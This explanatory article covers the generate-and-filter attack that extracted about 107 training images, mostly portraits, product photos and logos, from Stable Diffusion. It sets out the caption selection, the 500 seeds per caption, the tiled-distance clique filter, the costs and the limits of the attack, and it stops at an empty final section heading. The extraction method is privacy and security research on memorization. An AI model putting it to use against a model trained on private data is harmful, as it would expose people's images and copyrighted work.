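# Generate-and-filter extraction of training images from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

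## How text-to-image diffusion models work and what counts as a memorized image

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that generate pictures from written descriptions. Two of the best known in 2022 were Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, and Imagen, which Google did not release. Both learned from very large collections of captioned pictures, and their developers generally took the output to be new. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (January 2023) that both models can reproduce training images almost exactly. They generated many images and picked out the ones that looked memorized, a procedure that *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as the canonical extraction attack on this kind of model. Judging the result requires knowing how a model that starts from random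 noise could return a stored picture, and how close a copy has to be to count as memorized.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model is a noise remover. During training, a program takes a clean image x, picks a time step t at random between 1 and T, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise ε, an independent random number for every pixel value:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 at step 0 to nearly 0 at step T, so the picture is lightly speckled when t is small and close to static when t is large. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps, and with its settings the weight √aₜ on the original picture falls to about 0.6 percent by the last step.

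The network f receives the noised picture and the step number, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction:

L(x, t, ε) = ‖ε − f(√aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, t)‖²

Training lowers the average of this loss over all images, steps and noise draws. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because the first formula can be solved for x. At step t, the network's estimate of the clean image is (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · f(xₜ, t)) / √aₜ.

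Generation runs the other way. The program draws pure noise and calls the network on it again and again, each time taking away a little of the predicted noise. Ho and colleagues' update rule is

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − aₜ) · f(xₜ, t)) + σₜ · z

where αₜ is the ratio aₜ/aₜ₋₁, z is a fresh draw of noise (none on the last step) and σₜ sets how much of it to add. The many small steps are there because a single jump works badly. Countless pictures are compatible with a screen of static, and the guess with the smallest squared error is their average, which is a blur. Each step narrows the range, and the next guess is sharper.

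The random starting noise is called the seed. Different seeds normally produce different pictures, even when everything else stays the same. The 2023 attack depends on this, since it treats a picture that recurs across seeds as a sign of memorization.

Stable Diffusion adds a compression step, following the latent diffusion design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. An encoder first turns each image into a smaller grid of numbers. The model adds and removes noise on that grid, which takes much less computation than working on pixels, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels in a single pass.

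### Prompts, CLIP and LAION

An unconditional model generates images without a prompt or label. A text-to-image model also takes text as input, which a text encoder converts into vectors. In Rombach and colleagues' design, the denoising network uses these vectors at several of its layers through a mechanism called cross-attention. The text is the image's caption during training and the user's prompt during generation. The training loss has the same form as in an unconditional model.

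The caption matters for memorization. Static alone does not determine which picture lies underneath, so without a caption the network can hardly do better than output the blurred average. A caption that always accompanies the same picture removes that uncertainty, and the network can then, in principle, lower its loss by reproducing that picture. Carlini and colleagues draw a related contrast with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators. A GAN's generator gets only indirect information about the training images, through a second network that evaluates its output, whereas a diffusion model is trained directly to reconstruct them.

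Most systems also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Training drops the caption at random from some examples, so that one network can predict the noise with or without text. Generation then uses (1 + w) times the prediction with the prompt minus w times the prediction without it. A larger w gives cleaner pictures that vary less from seed to seed. Imagen and Stable Diffusion both adopted the technique (*Generative Models*, 2026).

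CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs and described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Each encoder outputs a list of numbers called an embedding, and training places the embeddings of a picture and its matching text close together in a shared space. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. CLIP can therefore score how well a caption fits a picture. It can also compare two pictures with far less computation than a pixel-by-pixel check, and Carlini and colleagues used it this way to find duplicates.

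Stable Diffusion's training images came from LAION-5B, a public dataset that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They collected images with alt-text, the short description that screen readers speak aloud and browsers show when an image fails to load. They then scored each image-text pair with CLIP and discarded English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 (0.26 for other languages), which reduced about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion.

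Two features of the dataset affect extraction. The released files list a web address and a caption for every image, so outsiders can read the captions and check a suspicious output against the originals. The data also contain many repeats. Carlini and colleagues note that dataset builders commonly remove entries whose address and caption are both identical, but most do not compare the images themselves. If hundreds of sites host the same publicity photo at their own addresses, this check removes none of the copies.

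### Three things an attacker might want

Carlini and colleagues distinguish three goals an attacker might have, the weakest of which is membership inference. The attacker has an image and wants to know whether it was in the training set. Training lowers the model's loss on training images, so an unusually low loss suggests membership. Computing the loss requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal computations. They tried this on models they had trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and the test worked best at moderate noise, between steps 50 and 300 out of 1,000. They conjecture that the prediction is easy for any picture when there is very little noise, and too hard for all of them when there is a lot.

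In a reconstruction attack, the attacker has part of a training image and tries to recover the rest. "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" tests this by masking the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture, having a model fill it in 5,000 times, and using the loss to choose the ten best attempts. Across 100 pictures, the results were substantially closer to the original when the model had trained on that picture than when it had not.

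Extraction is the strongest of the three attacks. The attacker starts without the image and recovers an almost identical copy. Extraction from Stable Diffusion worked with black-box access, which means sending prompts and receiving images, but it also required knowing training captions.

On the CIFAR-10 models, membership inference, the weakest goal, identified about 70 percent of the training images at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, while extraction, the strongest, recovered about 2.5 percent of the dataset. A count of extracted images is therefore a lower bound on how much a model leaks about its training data. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of the field, does not separate these goals. It defines training data extraction as "recovering, reconstructing, or identifying" information from a model's outputs, which covers much more than whole images. Counts under that definition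 would not be comparable with the 2023 counts.

### The definitions and the distance

Researchers who study memorization in language models can require a verbatim match, but that makes little sense for photographs, because re-saving a file changes its pixel values without meaningfully changing the picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore give two definitions based on a distance ℓ between two images and a threshold δ.

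- **(ℓ, δ)-extraction:** a training image x is extractable from a model f if there is an efficient algorithm A, which does not receive x as input, whose output x̂ = A(f) satisfies ℓ(x, x̂) ≤ δ.
- **(k, ℓ, δ)-eidetic memorization:** x is eidetically memorized if it is extractable and at most k images in the training set, x itself included, lie within distance δ of it.

The first definition requires that the extraction algorithm not receive x, which matters because it excludes existing inversion methods. These can start from a target picture and search for a numerical input that makes the generator produce something close to it. They work even on pictures the model never trained on, so reproducing pictures this way doesn't show that the model memorized them. The paper's attack uses ordinary text prompts, which make up a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Read literally, the definition still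 has a loophole, because for any picture there exists a program with that picture written into it. The definition makes sense only for a general procedure fixed in advance, which is how the paper applies it.

"Eidetic" refers to photographic memory, the ability to recall something after seeing it once, and k measures how far a case departs from that ideal. A model that reproduces an image with only one copy in the training set (k = 1) has memorized it in the strong sense. Reproducing an image with a thousand copies is less surprising, though the difference may not matter to the copyright owner.

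For the distance, the authors mostly use the root-mean-square difference between pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1:

ℓ2(u, v) = √( Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² / d )

Here d is the number of values in an image, which is 786,432 for a color picture of 512 × 512 pixels. The table gives some reference distances, and its middle column converts each one to the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

| ℓ2 distance | Typical difference per value | Reference point in Carlini and colleagues |
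|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 5 levels | Saving a picture as a JPEG at quality 50 (average) |
| 0.10 | about 26 levels | Threshold for counting near-duplicates in the training set |
| 0.15 | about 38 levels | Threshold for a successful extraction |
| above 0.30 | more than 76 levels | A generated Obama portrait and its nearest training images |

Stable Diffusion generated the portrait in the last row from the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama". The face is recognizable, but the picture does not count as memorized because its distance from every training image is more than 0.3. The authors call their definition intentionally conservative and acknowledge that new, recognizable pictures of a real person could still harm that person's privacy.

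Pixel distance can also miss some copies. Because it squares the differences, a large change in a small region can raise the distance substantially. Turning 2.25 percent of a picture from black to white is enough to reach the 0.15 threshold, even if every other pixel is identical. A generated image that copies a training picture except in one varying region can therefore fail the test. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, named such images template verbatims.

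The opposite error occurs with plain pictures, because the distance between two of them is small even when neither is a copy. On CIFAR-10, even a strict threshold of 0.05 mostly picked out blue skies and green landscapes. For Stable Diffusion, the authors guarded against this error by looking at every image that passed the 0.15 test.

### Two earlier experiments

The generate-and-filter idea came from work on text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 200,000 passages with each of three strategies, one of which started every passage with a few words from the web. They then ranked the passages by how likely each was to be memorized, using six different scores. Raw probability worked poorly because GPT-2 also assigned high probability to repeated phrases.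 It worked better to compare that probability with a second measure, such as how much an ordinary file compressor could shrink the passage. They suspected memorization when GPT-2 gave a passage high probability but the compressor could not shrink it much.

The team inspected 100 passages from each of the 18 combinations. Of these 1,800 candidates, 604 were unique memorized texts. For the best combination, 67 percent of the candidates were memorized. Some of the memorized texts contained people's names and contact details.

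To confirm that GPT-2 had memorized a candidate passage, researchers had to search the web for it and then ask OpenAI to check the unreleased training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later raised the possibility that such attacks had recovered much more than anyone could verify. Stable Diffusion mostly avoids this problem because its training data, LAION, is public. But the filter used on GPT-2 does not work for a black-box image generator, because it relied on the probability the model assigned to each passage, and the generator returns only images.

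The second predecessor, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, examined Stable Diffusion itself and appeared in December 2022, a month before the extraction paper. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues drew 9,000 captions at random from a LAION subset of 12 million images and generated one picture for each, without choosing seeds or discarding poor results. They compared every output with all 12 million images using SSCD, a network trained for copy detection. A higher SSCD score means two images are more alike, the reverse of ℓ2. About 170 outputs, or 1.88 percent, scored above 0.5 against some training image, and the researchers saw a significant amount of copying in that group, although a score above 0.5 does not confirm that an image is a copy. The true rate may still be higher, since they estimated that the search covered less than 0.6 percent of the training data.

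Their definition of replication was also different. They counted an image as containing replicated content if some object in its foreground or background appears identically in a training image, apart from minor variations like those from flipping or cropping. One of their examples is a sofa that appeared about 20 percent of the time when prompts contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", with different art on the wall above it. A near-copy, in the sense of the 2023 paper, has to match one training image across the whole frame. The sofa images would often fail that paper's ℓ2 test, because the new artwork alone can push the distance past 0.15. A faithful copy shifted sideways by a few dozen pixels could fail it as well.

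Somepalli and colleagues also found an early sign that duplication contributes to copying. The training images behind the closest matches had 34.1 copies each on average, compared with 11.6 for a random image from the subset. They doubted that duplication was the whole explanation, because if every image appeared 1,000 times, the model should come out the same as if each appeared once, given the same number of training updates. They suspected that copying happens because some images are repeated more than others, combined with text conditioning and training long enough to overfit part of the data.

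None of the 9,000 outputs matched the image whose caption was used as the prompt. A match was unlikely with a random caption and a single seed. Carlini and colleagues instead took captions from the most duplicated images and used 500 seeds for each.

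## How the attack on Stable Diffusion worked and what it required

Carlini and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion v1.4, which was trained on about 160 million captioned images. Generating 500 images for every caption would have meant 80 billion images, so they chose 350,000 captions that seemed worth trying and generated 500 images from each. They then flagged the captions whose outputs kept repeating and compared the most suspicious outputs with the real training images.

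### Picking the captions

The attack targeted images with many copies in the training set. Studies had found that language models are orders of magnitude more likely to memorize duplicated text than text that appears once, and there were signs that image models behave the same way. According to Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni's *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025), OpenAI had collected prompts for which its own image generator kept returning the same picture, and had found that the matching training images had many near-duplicates. CompVis, the research group that published Stable Diffusion, wrote in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* that it had taken no extra measures to deduplicate the data and had seen some memorization of duplicated images.

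Finding the duplicates takes a lot of computation, because matching identical files would miss copies that a website has resized or re-saved. Webster put the number of identical files in LAION-2B, the English-language part of LAION-5B, at around 500 million, while *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly 700 million duplicates of all kinds. The ideal test would be the ℓ2 distance between every two images, but 160 million images form about 13 quadrillion pairs, and each comparison covers 786,432 pixel values.

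Carlini and colleagues therefore used CLIP to reduce each image to an embedding of 512 numbers, about 1,500 times fewer than in the original image, and compared the embeddings instead. They counted two images as near-duplicates if their embeddings had a high cosine similarity, but they do not report the cutoff. CLIP embeddings reflect what a picture shows more than its exact pixels, so two different photos of the same subject could pass as duplicates. Such an error wastes 500 generations but cannot add a false extraction to the count, because a generated image must still match a training image.

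This search requires the training images, or at least their embeddings. For Stable Diffusion these were easy to get, because LAION had published CLIP embeddings along with the dataset. Webster and colleagues compressed those embeddings and searched all two billion images of LAION-2B in several days on a machine with 32 GB of memory. About 91 percent of the duplicates they flagged were genuine. An outsider cannot run the search if the developer keeps its training set private.

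The 350,000 most duplicated images make up about 0.2 percent of the training set, so choosing them cut the later work by a factor of roughly 460. But Webster and colleagues call duplication a weak filter, and *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) gives a reason. That study prompted Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 40 captions from each of about 50 groups of duplicated images, each with at least 250 copies. The model closely copied only some of the groups, and in each of those the captions resembled one another. The model may therefore never reproduce a publicity photo that hundreds of websites have described differently, even if the photo is among the most duplicated.

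If an image has 300 copies with 40 different captions, the attacker also has to choose which caption to use as the prompt. Carlini and colleagues write only that they used the corresponding captions. A different choice could have changed which images they recovered.

### Generating 500 images per caption

The attack generated 175 million images, using 500 seeds for each of the 350,000 captions. An attacker with black-box access does not choose or see the seeds.

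The attack used 500 seeds per caption because a model may reproduce a memorized picture only some of the time. Webster and colleagues saw this variation when they generated nine images for each of 100 of the most duplicated pictures. One caption, about the actor Sylvester Stallone, produced the same picture whatever the seed. Several other heavily duplicated pictures never came out as exact copies, though some came out nearly identical. Nine samples are plenty for a caption like the Stallone one, and the other 491 are meant for captions that reproduce the training image only occasionally.

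To save time, Carlini and colleagues used an option in Stable Diffusion's own code that takes fewer, larger denoising steps. Stable Diffusion learned to remove noise at 1,000 levels, but a program generating images can jump between widely spaced levels and remove more noise each time. This made generation about ten times faster and lowered the picture quality somewhat.

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" gives the speedup but not the number of sampling steps. Webster puts it at 50, which CompVis also used to evaluate the model. If that is right, the images were of ordinary quality for Stable Diffusion, and the tenfold speedup is relative to a much slower setting. Rougher images could put a near-copy over the 0.15 distance limit, so that it would not count as a successful extraction. This risk looks small for strongly memorized pictures, since Webster found that exact copies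 can appear after a single step.

A legal filing later compared the number of copies found with the 175 million generated images, which makes memorization look extremely rare. Carlini (2025) objected in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that the 500 generations for each caption are repeats of one experiment, so the number to cite is the 350,000 captions. Even dividing by 350,000 does not show how often ordinary users would get copies, because the captions belong to the most duplicated images in the training set and few users type a training caption word for word.

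### Comparing images tile by tile

Carlini and colleagues had only the generated images to work with, so they looked for captions that produced nearly the same image from several seeds. They call this stage membership inference, though it doesn't use the model's loss.

The results then depend on how "nearly the same" is defined. Plain ℓ2 distance gave many false matches, for example between images that shared a gray background and little else. Because ℓ2 averages over the whole frame, the distance can be small when a large area matches, even if a small area differs completely.

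Their solution was to cut each 512 × 512 image into 16 tiles of 128 × 128 pixels, compute the ℓ2 distance for each pair of matching tiles, and keep the largest of the 16 values. Writing uⱼ and vⱼ for tile j of images u and v:

tiled distance(u, v) = maxⱼ ℓ2(uⱼ, vⱼ)

Take two generated product photos with the same gray backdrop. One shows a mug and the other a watch, and each object fits inside the same tile. Suppose the images differ by 0.4 in that tile and are identical in the other 15. The plain distance is

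ℓ2(u, v) = √(0.4² / 16) = 0.1

which is low enough to pass for a near-copy under the 0.15 threshold. The tiled distance is 0.4, and the match disappears.

The tiled distance is the largest of the 16 tile distances, and the square of the plain distance is the average of their squares. The tiled distance is therefore at least as large as the plain distance and at most four times as large, so switching to tiles at the same cutoff can only remove matches.

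The tiled distance also removes some matches that are real copies. If the model has memorized a photograph of a T-shirt, including the person wearing it and the background, but varies the print on the shirt, the tiled distance treats the results as different pictures. The attack therefore tends to miss these copies, which Webster named template verbatims.

Tiling also doesn't help with pictures that are plain all over, such as empty blue skies. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some groups of images were still close in tiled distance without being near-perfect copies, and suggest that a measure closer to human perception might find more extracted images. They used the tiled distance only to find candidates, then used ordinary ℓ2 distance to decide whether a candidate matched a training image.

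### From repeated images to a ranked list

The next step treats the 500 images from one caption as a graph. Each image is a point, and a link joins any two images whose tiled distance is below a cutoff (which the paper again does not give). A single link hints at memorization, but it could also be a coincidence, because 500 images form 124,750 pairs. If two unrelated images had a one-in-a-million chance of falling below the cutoff, independently for each pair, about 12 percent of captions, or some 41,000 of the 350,000, would have at least one false link.

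Carlini and colleagues therefore flagged a caption only when its graph contained a clique of at least 10 images, meaning a set in which every image is linked to every other. This rule excludes chains, where A resembles B and B resembles C but A and C are clearly different pictures. They report in the preprint that cliques gave fewer false positives than single pairs did. They chose the size of 10 by hand to get an acceptable false-positive rate. That presumably meant checking some flagged images against the training set, so an attacker who couldn't do so would have to reuse their number or guess one.

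The clique rule misses pictures that a model reproduces only rarely. Suppose a caption yields a near-copy of one training image with probability q each time. The number of copies in 500 samples then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a flag is the chance of getting 10 or more:

P(flag) = Σₖ₌₁₀⁵⁰⁰ C(500, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(500, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 500.

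| Share of samples that are near-copies (q) | Expected copies in 500 | Chance of at least one copy | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 92% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 5 | 99% | 3% |
| 2% | 10 | over 99.9% | 54% |
| 3% | 15 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 4% | 20 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that q is the same for all of them. It also assumes that all copies link to one another, that no other image joins their clique, and that the caption produces copies of only one training image. These assumptions can fail for real captions. If a caption produced two different training images at 1 percent each, neither would be likely to reach ten copies, although 2 percent of the outputs would be near-copies. Copies that differ slightly from one another would also be harder to flag than the table suggests, because a few missing links can break up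 a clique.

Within those limits, the table shows that at a copy rate of 1 percent, the 500 images almost certainly include a near-copy, but the filter discards it 97 times out of 100. Generating more images would help only if the required clique stayed at 10, but coincidental cliques would then also become more common. The attack effectively detects captions that reproduce their training image at least about 2 percent of the time.

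Yarkoni and colleagues raise the same objection from their own work with Stable Diffusion, where some images that they could match to a specific training image appeared fewer than ten times, and some only once. But they generated only 25 to 50 images per prompt, so fewer than ten appearances does not necessarily mean a low rate. An image that appears five times in 50 would appear about 50 times in 500 and easily pass the filter. The single appearances are better evidence, because an image that appears at a rate of one in 50, or 2 percent, has only about an even chance of being flagged. Yarkoni and colleagues also question the assumption that each text goes with one image, and report that some short product phrases each produced several different templates mixed with new pictures.

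Finally, Carlini and colleagues ranked the flagged candidates by the mean distance between the images in each clique, with the tightest cliques first. Ten almost identical outputs are more likely to be memorized than ten that barely pass the cutoff. An attacker can compute this ranking without the training images and use it to decide which candidates to inspect first. Carlini and colleagues inspected the top 1,000 by eye and also measured their ℓ2 distances to the training images. The whole procedure recovered roughly a hundred training images.

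### What the attacker needs to know

The attack on Stable Diffusion needs only black-box access to the model. Carlini and colleagues also assume that the attacker, whether black-box or white-box, knows the captions of some training images.

That assumption covers only part of what they used, as the table shows.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Finding near-duplicates | The training images or their CLIP embeddings |
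| Writing the prompts | The captions of the chosen images |
| Generating 500 images per caption | Black-box access, and control over the number of steps for the tenfold speedup |
| Linking, flagging and ranking | Only the generated images |
| Confirming a match | The training images |

Controlling the number of steps requires slightly more than strict black-box access. Webster lists this control as a separate assumption and notes that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, gives it to users. An attacker without it could still run the attack, but more slowly.

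The training images appear in the table twice, and descriptions of the attack differ on how much this matters. Carlini and colleagues write that the extraction procedure does not use the real images and that they consulted those images only to evaluate the results. *Data Reconstruction* (2024), a theoretical paper on what should count as recovering training data, describes all of their attacks as assuming that the training data is given in advance. Both descriptions can be defended, depending on whether the attack includes making the list of 350,000 captions. Someone who already has the list needs training images only to confirm the matches, but Carlini and colleagues made it by comparing all 160 million training images with one another.

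Anyone can rebuild the list of captions from duplicated images for Stable Diffusion and confirm a match, since CompVis points readers to a website where they can search the training data. With a private dataset, an outsider would have to get the captions some other way and could not tell which ones belonged to duplicated images. The attack would still produce a ranked list of pictures the model generated repeatedly, but the outsider could not check it directly and would have to search the web for the originals.

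Confirming a match takes some work even with the training data at hand, because Stable Diffusion trained on randomly cropped square sections of pictures that were not square. A generated image may match any such section, so a thorough check requires measuring its distance from the original at every possible crop position.

An attacker who knows the caption already has part of the training example, but nearly all of the information in the extracted photograph must still come from the model. A ten-word caption cannot contain the lighting, the pose and the position of every object. *Data Reconstruction* gives a good answer to the objection that the attacker is merely filling in the rest, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program that sends one caption to the model is extremely short compared with any program that could produce the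 photograph without the model.

The attack does not always need the exact training caption. In the best-known example from Carlini and colleagues, a portrait of the evangelist Anne Graham Lotz had the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz", and the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" was enough to produce a copy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.031. This is one hand-picked case, but it suggests that an attacker could sometimes succeed with only a name.

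Later attacks relaxed the requirements to different degrees. Webster's method is faster but still starts from known captions, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* points out. Yarkoni and colleagues found working prompts without consulting the dataset.

### What it cost

Carlini and colleagues call the generation step computationally expensive but do not report how long it took. If one GPU produces one image per second, generating 175 million images takes about 48,600 GPU-hours, or 5.5 years on a single GPU. CompVis reports that training Stable Diffusion v1 took 150,000 GPU-hours on A100s. At the assumed speed and on comparable hardware, generating the images would have taken about a third as much computing time as training the model. The 256 GPUs that CompVis lists for training would have finished in about eight days.

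The estimate is inversely proportional to the assumed generation speed, falling to 2.8 GPU-years at two images per second and rising to 55 without the tenfold speedup. It excludes the duplicate search and the comparison of about 44 billion pairs of generated images across all the captions.

Stable Diffusion had created over 170 million images by October 2022, according to a rough estimate repeated in *Image-generating AI Can Copy and Paste from Training Data, Raising IP Concerns* from TRAILS, an AI research institute led by the University of Maryland. By that estimate, the attack generated about as many images as all of the model's users had in its first months.

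The expense prevents most individuals and many university groups from running the full experiment. Webster and colleagues call the approach brute force and say they limited themselves to 100 images because they lacked the same computing resources. Yarkoni and colleagues also call it resource-intensive. Webster later reduced the computation required by orders of magnitude with a score that needs only one denoising step.

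Most of the attack's compute goes to surveying 350,000 captions. Testing a single caption takes 500 images, or a little over eight minutes at one image per second. A photographer who knows the caption that accompanies a widely copied photo could run that test on one rented GPU. Running the attack on all 160 million captions would take about 2,500 GPU-years. That is why Carlini and colleagues needed the duplicate search, and why their results don't show how many less-duplicated images the same procedure would have recovered.

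### A way to measure leakage

Carlini and colleagues write that their main purpose was to demonstrate that diffusion models can memorize individual images, not to design the most practical attack. They mainly see the procedure as a way to measure how much a model leaks when someone prompts it with training captions. Its requirements would stop an outsider, but a developer has the training set, the captions and the model, and so can use it to audit a model before releasing it.

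Part of this framing is missing from the preprint of January 2023, which has the same two attackers and the same assumption about captions but not the statement about practicality. The preprint also uses the term data extraction "attack" in several places where the final version, from the USENIX Security conference in August 2023, uses "process" or "procedure". The experiment on Stable Diffusion was the same in both versions, but the final version makes a more modest claim about what it represents, and that claim fits the requirements better.

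Carlini wrote in 2025 that these papers measure the worst case and report lower bounds on memorization. The prompts are the worst case, since an attacker with the right captions has the best chance of success. The counts are lower bounds because the clique rule and the pixel threshold both discard real copies. They put a minimum on what a well-informed attacker could extract, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary user will see.

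In the final version of the 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues suggest that the caption requirement might not protect anyone in a privacy-sensitive dataset, such as one of annotated medical images, because the captions could follow a common format that an attacker could easily guess. Carlini later described a similar danger, in which a hospital trains a model on patient data and releases it, and an attacker queries the model to recover details about a particular patient.

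The 2023 experiments did not test the attack on a model trained on hospital scans, and there are reasons to doubt that it would work well on one. An attacker can easily guess a caption that follows a formula, but a caption such as "chest X-ray, no abnormality" may apply to thousands of patients and so would do little to single out one scan. A hospital's scans would also seldom have hundreds of copies in the training set, and the attack specifically looked for images with that many copies. The danger would be greater if each caption contained something both distinctive and guessable, such as a patient's name.

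Because the experiment could itself expose private pictures, Carlini and colleagues used models trained on publicly available images, so that nothing they recovered would be newly public. They recognized that this safeguard was incomplete, because people do not always intend their pictures to be online, and LAION contains medical photographs of several patients that became public by accident. Every person in the images they printed is therefore a public figure, such as a politician or musician, who had chosen to put the picture online. The portrait of Lotz came from her Wikipedia page and has a Creative Commons license that permits reuse.

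The researchers sent the paper before publication to the developers of the large models they had studied, to give them time to consider safeguards. The acknowledgements thank Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann, two of Stable Diffusion's creators, for comments on early drafts. The researchers argued that publication was responsible because the weakness did not appear to be causing anyone immediate harm, and a warning could prevent harm from later models trained on more sensitive data.

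Google had trained Imagen partly on images that are not public, so the model did not fit the rule about public data. The researchers reported how many images they had extracted from it but did not show any of them.

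## What the attack recovered from Stable Diffusion

The attack recovered 107 training images from Stable Diffusion v1.4. In 94 cases the generated picture was within an ℓ2 distance of 0.15 of the original, and Carlini and colleagues confirmed by eye that all 94 were near-copies. They found the other 13 while looking through the 1,000 highest-ranked candidates. These also looked like near-copies, but their distances were above 0.15.

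Carlini and colleagues gave the same two numbers in the preprint but a total of 109, which looks like an addition error. The final version has 107, though some later papers repeat the 109. The difference changes any rate calculated from the total by less than 2 percent.

The portrait of Anne Graham Lotz, one of the best copies, has a distance of 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of about 8 brightness levels out of 256. That is roughly one and a half times the error from saving a picture as a JPEG at quality 50, and about a fifth of the error the threshold allows. The paper shows several other copies of similar quality, all with distances under 0.05.

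The abstract reports "over a thousand" images extracted from state-of-the-art models, including personal photographs and company logos. About nine-tenths of the images, 1,280 in all, came from small models that the researchers had trained themselves on CIFAR-10, while Stable Diffusion and Imagen together yielded 133. The photographs and logos came from the two large models, since CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. Reading the abstract's figure as the count for Stable Diffusion alone would overstate the result about tenfold.

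### How well the ranking worked

Carlini and colleagues measured the ranked list's precision, the share of candidates above a given cutoff that are real copies. They could identify 50 memorized images with no false positives. With the cutoff low enough to include every extracted image, precision was still above 50 percent.

The second result implies that all 107 images were among roughly the first 213 candidates, because beyond that point they would make up less than half of the list. If the researchers counted copies the same way when they inspected 1,000 candidates by eye, the remaining 800 or so contained no more copies. Reading further down the list would probably have added little. To find more images, the attack would have needed other captions or a looser filter.

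The filter performs well given that it never uses the training images. Every caption tried near the top of the list yielded an extracted image, while captions picked at random from the 350,000 would yield one about once in 3,300 tries.

Someone attacking a different model should expect somewhat worse results, because the researchers tuned the clique size by hand and did not report testing it on a second set of captions. Without the training images, the attacker would also not know how far down the ranking to trust.

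Precision also depends on what counts as a copy, so the paper reports it separately for the 0.15 threshold and for inspection by eye. Every match within the threshold also looked like a near-copy to the researchers, but 13 of the 107 matches they judged to be near-copies (12 percent) fell outside it.

### Copies in the training set

The researchers then counted how many of the 160 million training images were near-duplicates of each extracted image, meaning within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1. This test is more exact than the CLIP search used to choose the captions. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates, though 100 images are less than one in a million of the training set.

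Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the company that supplied the computing power for training Stable Diffusion. The High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), includes a technical primer, agreed by both sides, that helps explain why repetition matters. Training adjusts the model's weights after each small batch of images. One image has only a limited effect, because the other images in its batch also influence the adjustment, and it does not come up again until training has gone through the whole set. A picture with 300 copies comes up 300 times in every pass, and each time it shifts the weights in much the same direction.

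Carlini and colleagues conclude from their counts that duplication is a major factor in extraction. They are probably right, but the counts alone are weak evidence, because the attack used only captions of heavily duplicated images, so the images it recovered were bound to have many copies. For the same reason, the researchers call the figure of 100 an upper bound. Images with fewer copies may also be extractable, but this experiment did not look for them.

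All 350,000 captions belonged to heavily duplicated images, yet more than 99.9 percent of them produced no confirmed copy. Heavy duplication is therefore far from sufficient for memorization, at least of the kind this attack can detect. According to the primer in the Getty case, the presumed main cause of memorization is duplication, in combination with patterns that the network cannot easily represent together with the rest of the data.

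The figure of 160 million training images may not include every image used to train the model. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that 2 billion images had gone into it (quoted in Lemley and Cooper, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026). Both figures can be right if training began on a larger collection and ended on a filtered part of it. In that case, the duplicate counts would be too low, because the model would also have been trained on copies outside the 160 million. The researchers would also have recorded a false positive if a generated image matched a picture that appeared only in the larger collection. Neither error would invalidate the 107 confirmed matches.

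### People, products and licenses

Of the 107 extracted images, 58 percent (about 62) are photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. Another 17 percent show products for sale, 14 percent are logos or posters, and the rest are other art or graphics.

The paper does not give the share of people among the 350,000 captions, so the 58 percent figure can't show whether Stable Diffusion memorizes faces more readily than other subjects. Websites copy publicity portraits and product shots from one another, and the mix of extracted images may reflect which ones had the most duplicates.

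All the images were publicly accessible on the web, but few came with permission to reuse them. About 35 percent had an explicit copyright notice that did not allow free reuse. Another 61 percent had no explicit notice, though their host website's general copyright terms may apply, as with product photos on a sales site. Several had a Creative Commons BY-SA license, which permits reuse if the user gives credit, links to the license and indicates any changes.

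The Lotz portrait is in this last group, but the model can reproduce it without the license. A user who received the copy couldn't tell from the picture alone that it was a copy, or whom to credit.

The number of extracted images can be higher or lower than the number of copyright infringements. An extracted image may be one that the user is allowed to copy, and a court may excuse some copying as fair use. Lemley and Cooper point out that the legal test for infringement in the United States is substantial similarity, so a copy need not be identical. A generated picture could therefore fail the 0.15 test by a wide margin and still infringe.

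### What the yield means

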